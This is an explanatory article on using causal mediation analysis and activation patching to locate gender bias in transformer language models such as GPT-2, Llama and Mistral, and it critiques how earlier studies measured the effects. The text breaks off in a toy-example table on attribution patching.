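# How social biases travel through the layers of transformer language models: evidence from causal mediation analysis

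## Social bias, transformer layers and causal mediation

Given a text, a language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Nothing in the prompt indicates the nurse's gender. The preference comes from patterns the model learned in training, and it arises from the word "nurse" somewhere between the model's first and last layers. Causal mediation analysis helps locate where this happens by measuring how much of an input's effect on an output passes through a chosen part in between. Researchers first used it to study gender bias in GPT-2 in 2020, and have since applied it to newer models and to other material, such as biographies and mortgage applications.

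A model shows social bias when its output differs systematically with a social group, or with a stereotype about one, and the task gives no reason for the difference. Favouring "he" after "The nurse lost his keys and said that" would not be bias, because "his" indicates the nurse's gender. Where there is no such cue, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats even odds between "he" and "she" as the unbiased answer. That baseline is debatable, since most nurses are women, and some studies compare a model's guesses with workforce statistics instead. The choice matters less for tracing a mechanism, because mediation analysis measures changes in the gap between the two words, and those changes are the same for either baseline.

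Newer models still show such patterns. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 short phrases in a schoolchild's style, mostly about subjects such as toys and hobbies, and asked each model to imagine the writer. On their index, where 0 means that every answer followed the stereotype, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored between 0.09 and 0.12, although a few control phrases that stated the gender outright lower these scores slightly. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 7B through the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The model came to assume "female" more often across occupations, but the raw model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

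### How "nurse" reaches the last word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The nurse said that" comes to four tokens, and the model keeps a separate vector, a long list of numbers, at each of the four token positions. At the start this vector encodes only the token itself and its place in the prompt. Each layer then reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Because layers add to it and never erase it, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

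final vector = starting code + everything the attention heads added there + everything the MLPs added there

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights that sum to 1 to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of what it reads from them to the residual stream at the current position. The smallest standard GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes the vector at one position, passes it through a large set of simple units called neurons, and adds the result at that same position, without access to the others.

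The model predicts the next word using only the vector at the last position, here "that". It compares this vector with a stored vector for each word in the vocabulary to give each word a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

The word "nurse" can therefore affect the prediction only if at least one attention head carries information about it to the last position. A counterfactual prompt, which is identical to the original except for the change under study, shows why. The counterfactual "The man said that" ends in the same token at the same position as the original, so the vector at "that" starts out the same in both. MLPs cannot introduce a difference, because each one processes a single position. If every attention head were disabled, the vector would go through the same steps under both prompts, and "she" would be equally likely after either.

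In a prompt such as "The nurse said that", it is still unclear how information from "nurse" reaches the last position, where the model predicts "she". An attention head at "that" could read the occupation word directly, or one head could copy information from "nurse" to "said" and a head in a later layer could copy it from there. It is also unclear whether attention moves the gender or the occupation. An early MLP at "nurse" might add "probably female" before attention moves the information, or attention might move the occupation and a late MLP at the last position might convert it to "she". Someone who wanted to remove the stereotype would have to look near the occupation word in the first case and near the output in the second.

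### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. It might recover "female" from the vector at "nurse" almost every time, even if the model's prediction depended on something else. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the shorter conference version of the study by Vig and colleagues, criticizes much of the earlier interpretability work for measuring whether information exists in a model but not whether the model uses it. Whether the model uses it is a causal question, and statisticians already had terms for analyzing such questions.

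The definitions come from Judea Pearl's 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Pearl considers a drug that can cause headaches. Patients who get headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. If treated patients recover more often, we need to work out how much of the improvement is due to the drug and how much to the aspirin. The aspirin is the mediator, a variable through which the treatment may have part of its effect.

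Write x for "no drug" and x′ for "drug". Let Z(x) be the amount of aspirin a patient takes without the drug, and Z(x′) the amount that same patient takes with it. Let Y(x, z) be the patient's outcome under treatment x and aspirin intake z. Then:

- Total effect = Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))
- Direct effect = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x))
- Indirect effect = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

The total effect is the change in outcome when a patient gets the drug and is free to take any amount of aspirin. The direct effect is the change when the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is the change when the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it, so any change must come from the aspirin. Pearl averages each effect over the population.

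Pearl calls these effects natural because each patient keeps their own level of aspirin. The older controlled direct effect fixes the same aspirin dose for everyone. It has no indirect counterpart because holding variables constant cannot stop the drug from acting directly, so the indirect effect lacked a usable definition before Pearl's paper.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they may not in a nonlinear one. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. The patient recovers when given the drug, so the total effect is 1. Giving the drug while holding aspirin at its untreated level of zero has no effect, so the direct effect is 0. Aspirin without the drug has no effect either, so the indirect effect is also 0. In general,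 the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from drug to no drug. For this patient the reverse direct effect is −1, because taking away the drug while keeping the aspirin undoes the recovery, and 0 − (−1) = 1. Transformers are nonlinear, so if a head's indirect effect is 30% of the total, the rest of the model does not necessarily account for the other 70%.

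### The same quantities for "nurse" and "man"

Vig and colleagues applied the definitions to language models. The prompt takes the place of the patient, swapping "nurse" for "man" takes the place of the drug, and the mediator is whichever internal part the researcher examines. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) organises the field of causal interpretability by this choice, with candidates ranging from single neurons and attention heads to whole layers and the sparse features of later work. What counts as a direct effect therefore depends on the mediator. If the mediator is one attention head in a model with 144, the direct effect includes everything that flows through the other 143.

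As their outcome, Vig and colleagues took the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities, with the pronoun that goes against the stereotype on top:

y = p("he") / p("she")

After "The nurse said that" the ratio is 3.1 / 22.4, or about 0.14. After "The man said that", GPT-2 gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so the ratio is about 13.1. They express each effect as a proportion of the starting value, because the ratio varies so widely from prompt to prompt:

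total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

The printed figure of 92.6 comes from the rounded ratios; calculating from the percentages gives 93.8. This means the odds of "he" against "she" are about 95 times as high after "man" as after "nurse".

Part of the total effect of 93 comes from the model's correct response to the word "man", so the number does not measure bias alone. A model that gave "he" and "she" even odds after "nurse" should still favour "he" after "man", and with the same he-to-she ratio of 13.1 it would have a total effect of about 12.

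A different scale makes the two parts easy to separate. The probability of a word is proportional to e raised to its logit, so when one divides one probability by another everything else cancels:

logit("he") − logit("she") = ln( p("he") / p("she") )

This quantity, the logit difference, is ln(3.1 / 22.4) = −1.98 after "nurse" and ln(31.5 / 2.4) = +2.57 after "man", so the total effect is 4.55 logits. Of that, 1.98 is the distance from the stereotyped answer to even odds, and the remaining 2.57 is the response to a word that actually specifies gender. Raising e to the power of 4.55 and subtracting 1 converts the effect back to the first scale, giving 93.8 again, up to rounding.

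The two scales can make the same mediator's effect look very different in size. A head that accounts for half of the shift in logits (2.28 out of 4.55) has an effect of e^2.28 − 1, or about 8.7, on the ratio scale, which is only 9% of the total. If two such heads act independently, their separate effects on the ratio scale sum to about 17.5, while their combined effect is 93.8. The ratios alone could therefore suggest that the heads amplify each other, even though their effects on the logits simply add.

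Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference for a related reason. The residual stream is a sum, and the logit difference is a linear function of it, apart from a rescaling step before the output. A part that adds 1 in favour of "he" therefore adds 1 whatever the other parts do. In contrast, adding 2 to a word's logit might raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead, because a change that simply damages the model pushes all words towards equal scores. This shrinks the gap between "he" and "she", which can look like a reduction in bias, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the individual words as well.

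### Activation patching

To compute an indirect effect in a network, one needs the output for the "nurse" prompt with the mediator at its "man" value. Activation patching produces exactly that, by copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. Suppose the mediator is one attention head:

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on "The nurse said that", but when the computation gets to that head, overwrite its output with the saved one. All later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.
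3. Read the logit difference between "he" and "she" at the last position.
4. Subtract the −1.98 of an ordinary "nurse" run.

If the patched run gives −0.98, the head has an indirect effect of 1 logit, about 22% of the total. This takes three passes through the model, one for each prompt and one with the patch (*PatchLens*, 2026). A full study repeats the third pass for every layer and position of interest, over many pairs of prompts. The procedure, sometimes with small variations, is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

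The direct effect needs the opposite patch. As Rocchetti and Ferrara (2024), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models*, lay out, one saves the mediator's value from the original sentence and puts it into the run on the altered one. All three effects therefore come from four runs, each compared with the one at the top left:

| | Mediator at its "nurse" value | Mediator at its "man" value |
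|---|---|---|
| Prompt "The nurse said that" | ordinary run, −1.98 | patched run, gives the indirect effect |
| Prompt "The man said that" | patched run, gives the direct effect | ordinary run, +2.57, gives the total effect |

Nobody can carry out the patched runs in a clinical trial. A doctor would have to give an untreated patient the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken under treatment, but can only learn that amount by treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Randomising does not help, because it compares two different groups, while the definition requires the same people under both conditions. Much of Pearl's paper covers the extra assumptions under which a researcher could still estimate the effects. These assumptions are unnecessary for a trained network, because its weights stay fixed and one run does not affect the next. A researcher can run the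 same prompt through the model under any number of interventions, and so can compute the indirect effect for a given prompt and mediator instead of estimating it.

The effect of a patch needs careful interpretation because it can come from any difference between the two prompts. "Nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender, since only one is an occupation, so a different counterfactual could single out different parts of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language.

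A large indirect effect also does not show that the bias arose in the patched component. The saved output of a late head reflects the earlier computation in the "man" run. If an early MLP computes the gender and the head only passes it along, patching the head will still shift the pronoun prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Patching the neuron's correct output into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", so the head looks irrelevant in that experiment.

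Small effects can also mislead. Suppose GPT-2 switches to "he" only when two heads in the same layer both carry "man". Patching either head alone changes nothing, so each has an indirect effect of zero, although the pair is responsible for all 4.55 logits. If either head were sufficient, each would show the full 4.55, and the effects would sum to twice the total. Something close to this second case occurs in real models, where backup heads sometimes compensate when researchers knock out an important head. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for roughly 70% of what the missing part had contributed. Researchers can address these problems by patching in both directions. Copying "man" values into the "nurse" run tests whether a part is sufficient to change the answer, while copying "nurse" values into the "man" run tests whether it is necessary.

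Patching one part of a model at a time can miss interactions between parts. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) measured this loss for an idealised case in which the output is a cubic polynomial of two parts and the first part feeds the second through a linear relation. The polynomial has ten coefficients, but single patches fix only seven of the ten dimensions, however many are run. The other three describe possible interactions between the parts and can be detected only by patching both at once. With five parts, the undetected share rises from 30% to 71.4%. The practical error may be much smaller. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit that identifies which of two people receives an object, changing an upstream head altered a downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of that effect's typical size. Kadu et al. treat this result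 as exploratory, and it concerns names rather than stereotypes. Still, it gives some reason to think that single-part measurements can be roughly right even without a guarantee.

### Why patching a whole layer locates nothing

Using the entire residual stream after a given layer as the mediator produces the same result in every transformer, and this result is easy to mistake for a finding. An example is copying the vectors at all four positions after layer 5 from the "man" run into the "nurse" run.

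Layer 6 takes its input from those four vectors and from nothing else. Since they are now exactly the vectors of the "man" run, layer 6 computes exactly what it computed there, and so does every layer after it. The logit difference comes out at +2.57. With the whole stream after layer k as the mediator, then,

Y(nurse, Z(man)) = Y(man, Z(man))

and the indirect effect equals the total effect. The direct effect is zero by the same reasoning, because putting all the "nurse" vectors into the "man" run recreates the "nurse" run. Nothing in the argument depended on the number 5. In a 12-layer model the experiment returns 4.55 logits twelve times over, and a chart of the results would show twelve equal bars. It would look as though every layer were saturated with bias. The bars would be equally flat if a single MLP in layer 2 did all the work, or if the conversion from "nurse" to "she" took place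 in the last layer, so the chart cannot help anyone decide between the two. Vig and colleagues note a close relative of this fact for neurons: if one patches all of them together at the occupation word, the indirect effect equals the total effect by definition.

A patch can locate an effect only if it leaves out part of the model's state. One option is to copy only what a layer adds to the running sum, meaning the output of its heads or of its MLP, and leave the rest of the sum unchanged. The patch then no longer automatically reproduces the total effect, so the measured effect can differ between layers.

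The other option is to patch the residual stream at one position at a time. For two of the positions, the results at both ends of the model are known in advance. Before the first layer, replacing the vector at "nurse" with the vector at "man" is the same as changing the word, so it produces the full effect of 4.55 logits. A patch at "that", the last position, does nothing at this point because its vector is still identical in both runs. After the final layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at "that", so patching it produces the full effect and patching "nurse" produces none. In between, the effect must move from the occupation word to the last position, possibly through "said", and attention carries the information across in the layers where this happens.

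## GPT-2 and occupations: the first mediation study of gender bias

In 2020, Vig and colleagues published the first study to trace gender bias with causal mediation analysis. They worked mainly with GPT-2, in five sizes from 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). These models are long obsolete, but the study still matters because later researchers reused its prompts, its ratio measure and often its conclusions, some of which result more from the measure than from GPT-2 itself.

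### From occupation to pronoun, and from pronoun to occupation

For the first experiment, Vig and colleagues filled 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] said that" and "The [occupation] was promoted because", with 169 occupations each, producing 2,873 prompts. They used crowdworkers' ratings to determine each occupation's stereotypical gender. For the counterfactual prompts, they replaced female-stereotyped words such as "nurse" with "man" and male-stereotyped words such as "doctor" with "woman". The outcome was the pronoun ratio from the "nurse" example, changed to "she" over "he" for male-stereotyped words.

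The mediators were neurons at the position of the occupation word. Vig and colleagues call each entry of a layer's output vector a "neuron", and GPT2-small has 768 of them per layer. They also include the word's starting vector, before any layer has acted on it, as layer 0.

The second experiment tests which occupation the model links to a pronoun. It uses sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two test sets for working out whom a pronoun refers to. One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that the model has linked "she" to the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The outcome is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". The counterfactual prompt replaces "she" with "he".

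The two prompts differ only in their last word, so the vectors at "nurse" and "farmer" are identical in both runs. Only the last position can differ, including its attention weights, which set how strongly each head there draws on the earlier words. Vig and colleagues patched these weights. This changed how much a head drew on each position but did not change the earlier vectors.

Both designs are narrow. Referees for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published a shorter version of the study, objected that the occupation prompts test little more than associations with single words. One pointed out that verbs such as "cry" and "drive" can carry stereotypes of their own, and that longer sentences may contain several conflicting cues.

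### How large the effects were

Averaged over the occupation prompts, the total effect was 112 for GPT2-small and 225 for GPT2-xl, the largest model. It did not rise steadily with size, as it was 131 for the smallest model and 97 for the second largest. For a copy of GPT2-small with random weights it was 0.12, so the effect comes from training. On Winobias the effects were far smaller and mostly grew with model size, from 0.12 for the smallest model to 1.05 for the largest.

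The Winobias figures come from a filtered set of sentences. Vig and colleagues dropped every sentence with a negative total effect, meaning that the swap moved the model against the stereotype, and then dropped the weakest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT2-small, which implies that about 44 had negative effects. For the smallest model it left 61, which implies that about half of the 160 had negative effects. Without the filter, the smallest model's average effect was close to zero, at 0.012.

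The occupation figures have a different weakness, because a few very large ratios can dominate an average. Suppose that swapping the word shifts the logit difference by 2 in one prompt and by 6 in another. On the ratio scale, these effects are 6.4 and 402, which average 204. A prompt with the average shift of 4 logits would have an effect of only 54. The real prompts also vary widely. After "man", the odds of "he" over "she" ranged from 3 to 55 depending on the template. So although GPT2-xl has twice the average effect of GPT2-small, it is not necessarily twice as biased. Doubling the odds adds only 0.69 to the logit difference, and a few extreme prompts could also double the average.

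The effects also differed greatly between groups of occupations. For GPT2-small, Vig and colleagues list an average effect of 129 for female-stereotyped occupations and 15 for male-stereotyped ones, and they suggest that stereotypes about women's jobs are stronger. But the labels are probably swapped. The overall average is 112, so the group averaging 129 must make up about 85% of the occupations, and the study's list contains nearly five times as many male-stereotyped occupations as female-stereotyped ones. The results for the other four model sizes lead to the same conclusion. If the labels are swapped, replacing a word like "doctor" with "woman" had a larger effect on GPT-2 than replacing a word like "nurse" with "man".

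Vig and colleagues used logarithms when they compared the effects with human ratings of the occupations. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.45 across the models, so GPT-2's associations partly match the stereotypes that people report.

### Ten heads and 4% of the neurons

On Winobias, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. To find how many heads were needed to reproduce the full effect, Vig and colleagues started with the head with the largest effect and kept adding whichever head raised the effect most. In GPT2-small, patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six added came from layers 4 and 5, counting from 0. Some of the strongest heads had recognisable roles. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, one head in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the person the stereotype suggests, another in layer 5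 attended to the words just after that person, and one in layer 4 attended to the other person.

The researchers ranked every neuron by its individual effect, then patched the strongest ones together. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. Of that 4%, 57% were in layers 0 and 1, compared with about 15% if they had been spread evenly across the layers.

Researchers still cite the 4% figure as evidence that gender bias in GPT-2 is sparse, for example in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026). But matching the total effect is a weak test of sparsity, because different parts of the model have opposite effects that partly cancel out. For example, if 55 parts each shift the logit difference by +0.1 and another 45 each shift it by −0.1, patching all 100 shifts it by +1, and so does patching any ten of the 55. Ten per cent of the parts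 are then enough to match the total, even though all the parts have effects of the same size.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) returned to the same GPT-2 models and prompts with an algorithm that searches for the set of parts with the largest combined effect. They found that about half of the heads or neurons raised the bias measure and half lowered it. In GPT2-small, the best set they found using at most 15% of the neurons had an effect of 8,655, compared with a total effect of 112 for changing the word itself. If a minority of neurons can exceed the total effect by this much, the share of neurons needed to match it is a poor measure of how widely the effect is spread.

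The concentration in layers 0 and 1 is partly a result of where the patches were. Vig and colleagues patched neurons only at the occupation word, where a patch has less effect in later layers because attention has already moved the information to other positions. The experiment therefore favored early neurons, and it would have missed a late layer that turned the occupation into a gender at the last position. The results also don't show that the early neurons and the middle-layer heads form a single path, because the two were measured on different sentences with different outcomes.

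The pattern largely disappeared when Vig and colleagues replaced the occupation with "person" and measured the probability of "they". Only about 30 of the 100 strongest neurons in GPT2-small were in layers 0 and 1 in this test. This may mean that GPT-2 has no compact representation of gender-neutral reference, but "they" is a poor test of that because the model may be predicting a plural.

Results from other model families only partly matched those from GPT-2. Transformer-XL and XLNet can also predict text from left to right, and in both, a few heads again accounted for much of the effect. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa are masked models, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides. There is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words with these models, so Vig and colleagues tried six. In BERT-large, a few heads dominated under one scoring method, but none stood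 out under another.

The neuron results carried over even less well. None of the five models had GPT-2's sharp drop after layer 0, and in Transformer-XL the effects rose through the first third of the layers. The link between size and bias also depended on the test. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had bigger total effects than the base versions on Winobias but smaller ones on the occupation prompts, where RoBERTa's total effect fell from 29.6 in the base version to 1.8 in the larger one.

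### Do neurons amplify each other?

Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of the components' separate effects with the effect of patching all the components at once. For attention heads, the two figures differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, and the researchers concluded that heads act mostly independently. For neurons in GPT2-small, the separate effects summed to 4.0 while the joint effect was 112.3, and they concluded that neurons act "synergistically", compounding one another's effects.

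As in the earlier example of two independent heads, a ratio measure creates this gap even when the parts do not interact, and the gap widens with the number of parts. If ten parts each multiply the odds by 1.6, each has a separate effect of 0.6, and these effects sum to 6. Together, the parts multiply the odds by 1.6 to the power of 10, or about 110, for a joint effect of about 109. In logits, each part adds 0.47 and all ten add 4.7, so the gap disappears.

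More generally, if independent parts multiply the odds by r₁, r₂ and so on, then:

- Sum of separate effects = (r₁ − 1) + (r₂ − 1) + …
- Joint effect = r₁ × r₂ × … − 1

When thousands of neurons each have a tiny effect, r − 1 is almost equal to ln r, so the sum of the separate effects is roughly the logarithm of the joint ratio. For GPT2-small, that logarithm is ln 113.3 = 4.7, which is fairly close to the sum of 4.0 that Vig and colleagues found.

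| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | ln(1 + joint effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT2-small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT2-medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT2-large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT2-xl | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

This comparison is rough. The last column takes the logarithm of an average, which is higher than the average of the logarithms, and the difference could be large when prompts vary this much. The effects of neurons in different layers also overlap. Patching all of layer 0 already amounts to changing the word, so adding the separate effects of later layers counts some of the same influence twice. A better test would measure each neuron's effect on the logit difference, one layer at a time, and check whether the joint shift is larger than the sum of the separate shifts. Vig and colleagues repeated several of their analyses with other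 measures, one of them logarithmic, but they did not repeat this analysis, so their figures don't show whether neurons amplify each other.

The choice of scale may also explain why heads looked so different from neurons. When effects are small, adding up changes in the ratio gives nearly the same result as adding up changes in its logarithm. If ten equal and independent heads together raise the ratio by 25%, their separate effects sum to 22.6%. The gap is about 10% of the joint effect, which is within the range that Vig and colleagues found for heads. The Winobias effects are hundreds of times smaller than the occupation effects, so heads would look additive on Winobias and neurons would look synergistic on the occupation prompts even if both acted independently.

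Yan and colleagues kept the ratio measure and ran into the same difficulty. They patched pairs of heads and pairs of MLP layers, subtracted the two separate effects from the joint one, and treated the remainder as a sign of nonlinear interaction. For two independent parts, this remainder is (r₁ − 1)(r₂ − 1), which is zero only if one of the parts has no effect. Their search over neurons suggests that effects are close to additive on the logit scale. When they raised the limit on the share of GPT2-small's neurons from 2.5% to 5%, 10% and 15%, the effect rose from 48 to 146, 1,320 and 8,655. Yan and colleagues call this growth exponential and the nonlinearity surprising. In logits, however, the four values are roughly 3.9, 5.0, 7.2 and 9.1, an increase of about 0.4 for every further 1% of neurons, which is close to the straight line one would expect if neurons simply added their contributions.

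Another of their results is better evidence that neurons interact. If every neuron added a fixed amount to the logit difference, the neurons with the largest separate effects would form the best set. Yet the top 15% by separate effect reached only 141, while the set chosen as a whole reached 8,655. Averaging ratios over very different prompts might account for some of this gap. More likely, many of the individually strong neurons carry the same information, so patching one adds little once another has been patched. That would be an interaction, but it would reduce the joint effect.

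### When direct and indirect effects add up

For heads on Winobias, the total effect was roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Vig and colleagues called this surprising in a nonlinear model. An identity from Pearl makes clear what it requires. Let Y(he, Z(she)) be the outcome for the prompt ending in "he" when the mediator keeps its value from the "she" run, and compare outcomes by subtraction. Then:

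Y(he, Z(he)) − Y(she, Z(she)) = [Y(he, Z(she)) − Y(she, Z(she))] + [Y(he, Z(he)) − Y(he, Z(she))]

This always holds, because Y(he, Z(she)) appears once with each sign and cancels. The left side is the total effect and the first bracket is the direct effect. The second bracket is the effect of changing the mediator in the "he" run, whereas the indirect effect changes it in the "she" run. Pearl writes this bracket as minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from "he" to "she". James Robins and Sander Greenland had already named it the total indirect effect in 1992, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

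The ordinary indirect effect can take the place of the second bracket only if changing the mediator has the same effect under both prompts:

Y(he, Z(he)) − Y(he, Z(she)) = Y(she, Z(he)) − Y(she, Z(she))

Statisticians call this a no-interaction condition. It fails for Pearl's patient whose drug works only with aspirin. Vig and colleagues needed the condition for their simple sum, so they compared its two sides for every head and every Winobias sentence. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, and explained 78% of the variation. The condition therefore held well on average but less reliably in individual cases.

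The direct and indirect effects also sum to nearly the total effect when both are small. Suppose that one head multiplies the ratio by 1.10 and the rest of the model independently multiplies it by 1.15. The total effect is 0.265, and the direct and indirect effects sum to 0.25. With factors of 10 and 11, the total effect would be 109 and the sum only 19. Vig and colleagues found that the effects approximately summed to the total on Winobias, but this might not hold on the occupation prompts, where effects are much larger. Their neuron experiment can't be used to test this, because patching all the neurons at once makes the direct effect zero by definition.

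Separating the direct and indirect effects shows how much of the pronoun's influence depends on attention weights. When Vig and colleagues patched all the attention heads at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest. The direct effect may come from the pronoun itself, since "he" could make "was caring" less likely regardless of whom it refers to.

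### Before and after debiasing

Two years later, Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, applied the method to GPT2-small before and after attempts to reduce its bias. They used two kinds of additional training. One swaps gendered words in the training text, so that "her study" becomes "his study". The other increases dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to weaken associations between words. They also fine-tuned models to detect toxic comments.

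The total effect on occupation prompts fell from 2.9 in the original model to 2.0 after word swapping and 1.9 after dropout. Fine-tuning on toxic comments reduced it to 0.12. These values cannot be compared with the 112 that Vig and colleagues found, partly because Jeoung and Diesner used only four templates. The 2.9 is lower than their figures for both male-stereotyped occupations (4.0) and female-stereotyped occupations (30.2), so it cannot be a simple average of the two.

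After fine-tuning, the total effect is 0.12, which means that replacing "engineer" with "woman" hardly changes the odds of "she" against "he". Even an unbiased model should score far higher, because "woman" specifies gender. GPT2-small with random weights had the same score in the original study. The low score is therefore weak evidence for Jeoung and Diesner's suggestion that fine-tuning may itself work as a form of debiasing.

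The neurons that changed most were in layers 0 and 1. These layers had the largest effects originally, so their effects could also shrink the most, and a uniform weakening of the whole model would produce a similar pattern. The location of the strongest attention heads varied more. They were in layer 0 in the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after word swapping, and in layer 10 after fine-tuning on toxic comments. The result for the original model conflicts with the earlier study by Vig and colleagues, which also used Winobias but found the strongest heads of the same model in layers 4 and 5.

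Debiasing had mixed results on other bias tests. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to its opposite, word swapping lowered GPT-2's score from 56.9% to 55.0%, slightly closer to the neutral 50%, while dropout raised it to 57.6%. On one of six tests of how closely a model associates gendered names with topics such as careers and the arts, word swapping raised the score from almost zero to 0.86, indicating more bias.

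Later work has not settled which layers matter most. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) searched GPT2-small's 144 heads for those that bring gender bias to the last position. According to *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the heads it found were mostly in the last four layers, and most other studies of biased heads and neurons also point to late layers. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) instead found more gender-related neurons in the early layers of two newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, although Llama also had some in its last few layers. Competing methods selected neurons in later layers, but did worse when the researchers switched off the selected neurons to check that they mattered.

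## Llama and Mistral: from an occupation word to a pronoun

Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons and heads of GPT-2 by the size of their effects, which doesn't show what each part does. In *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, Prakash and Lee (2024) instead wrote down a chain of concepts that a model might go through, then looked for the parts responsible for each link. For the prompt "The doctor said that", the word "doctor" would lead to the concept "male", which would combine with information about the sentence's grammar to produce "he". They call such a concept a feature.

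The researchers tested the chain on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B and on Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, with 32 attention heads per layer. The 825 prompts combined 40 male-stereotyped and 15 female-stereotyped occupations with 15 templates. A patch counted as a success if it reversed which of the two pronouns had the higher logit, for example by raising the logit of "she" above that of "he" after "doctor".

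### Early MLPs at the occupation word

Prakash and Lee suspected that the stereotype arises in the early layers, at the occupation word itself. In five quick trials, they copied the whole residual stream at that word from a prompt about one occupation into a prompt about another, and the pronoun order often reversed. This is unsurprising, since patching the whole stream in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word. They learned more by patching the MLP outputs and the attention heads separately, which showed that the MLPs in the lower layers caused most of the effect.

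For the full experiment, they saved the MLP outputs at "wrestler" and "nanny" in every template. They then copied the "nanny" outputs into the prompts about male-stereotyped occupations and the "wrestler" outputs into the rest. In LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, patching a single layer between 1 and 6 reversed the order in many prompts. Patching layers 1 to 5 together reversed it in 75% of prompts for LLaMA-3-8B, 73% for Mistral-7B, and a smaller share for LLaMA-2-7B.

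Some of the failures came from how the models split words into tokens. "Entrepreneur" becomes three tokens, "entrepr", "ene" and "ur", and the patch covered only the last. When Prakash and Lee paired such words with an occupation that had the opposite stereotype and the same number of tokens, such as "librarian", and patched every token, the order reversed.

The neurons with the strongest effects in GPT-2 were also in the first layers, but both studies patched MLPs or neurons at the occupation word, where early layers have an advantage. The totals also don't show the direction of the effect. Since 40 of the 55 occupations are male-stereotyped, a patch that worked for all of these and none of the others would score 73%. Prakash and Lee give no breakdown, but their sample texts include at least one reversal from "she" to "he", for "childcare worker".

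### Attribution patching

Attention then has to carry the information to the last position. Each of these models has 1,024 attention heads, and testing every head at every position takes a separate run for each combination and prompt. Prakash and Lee therefore used attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* as a shortcut for finding parts worth testing properly.

The shortcut treats the model as if it were linear near the original run. Let a be an activation in the original run, a′ the same activation in the counterfactual run, and y the logit difference. Then:

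estimated effect of the patch = (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

The gradient ∂y/∂a is the rate at which y changes when a changes slightly and everything else in the input stays the same. If the activation is a vector, one multiplies entry by entry and sums the results. The two activations come from one forward pass on each prompt, and a single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradients for every part of the model. For GPT2-xl and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as long as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one.

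A toy example shows when the estimate works. Suppose that a head's output is a single number a, and that later layers turn it into the logit difference along an S-shaped curve:

y = −2 + 4 / (1 + e^(−a))

| Change in a | Slope at the start | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
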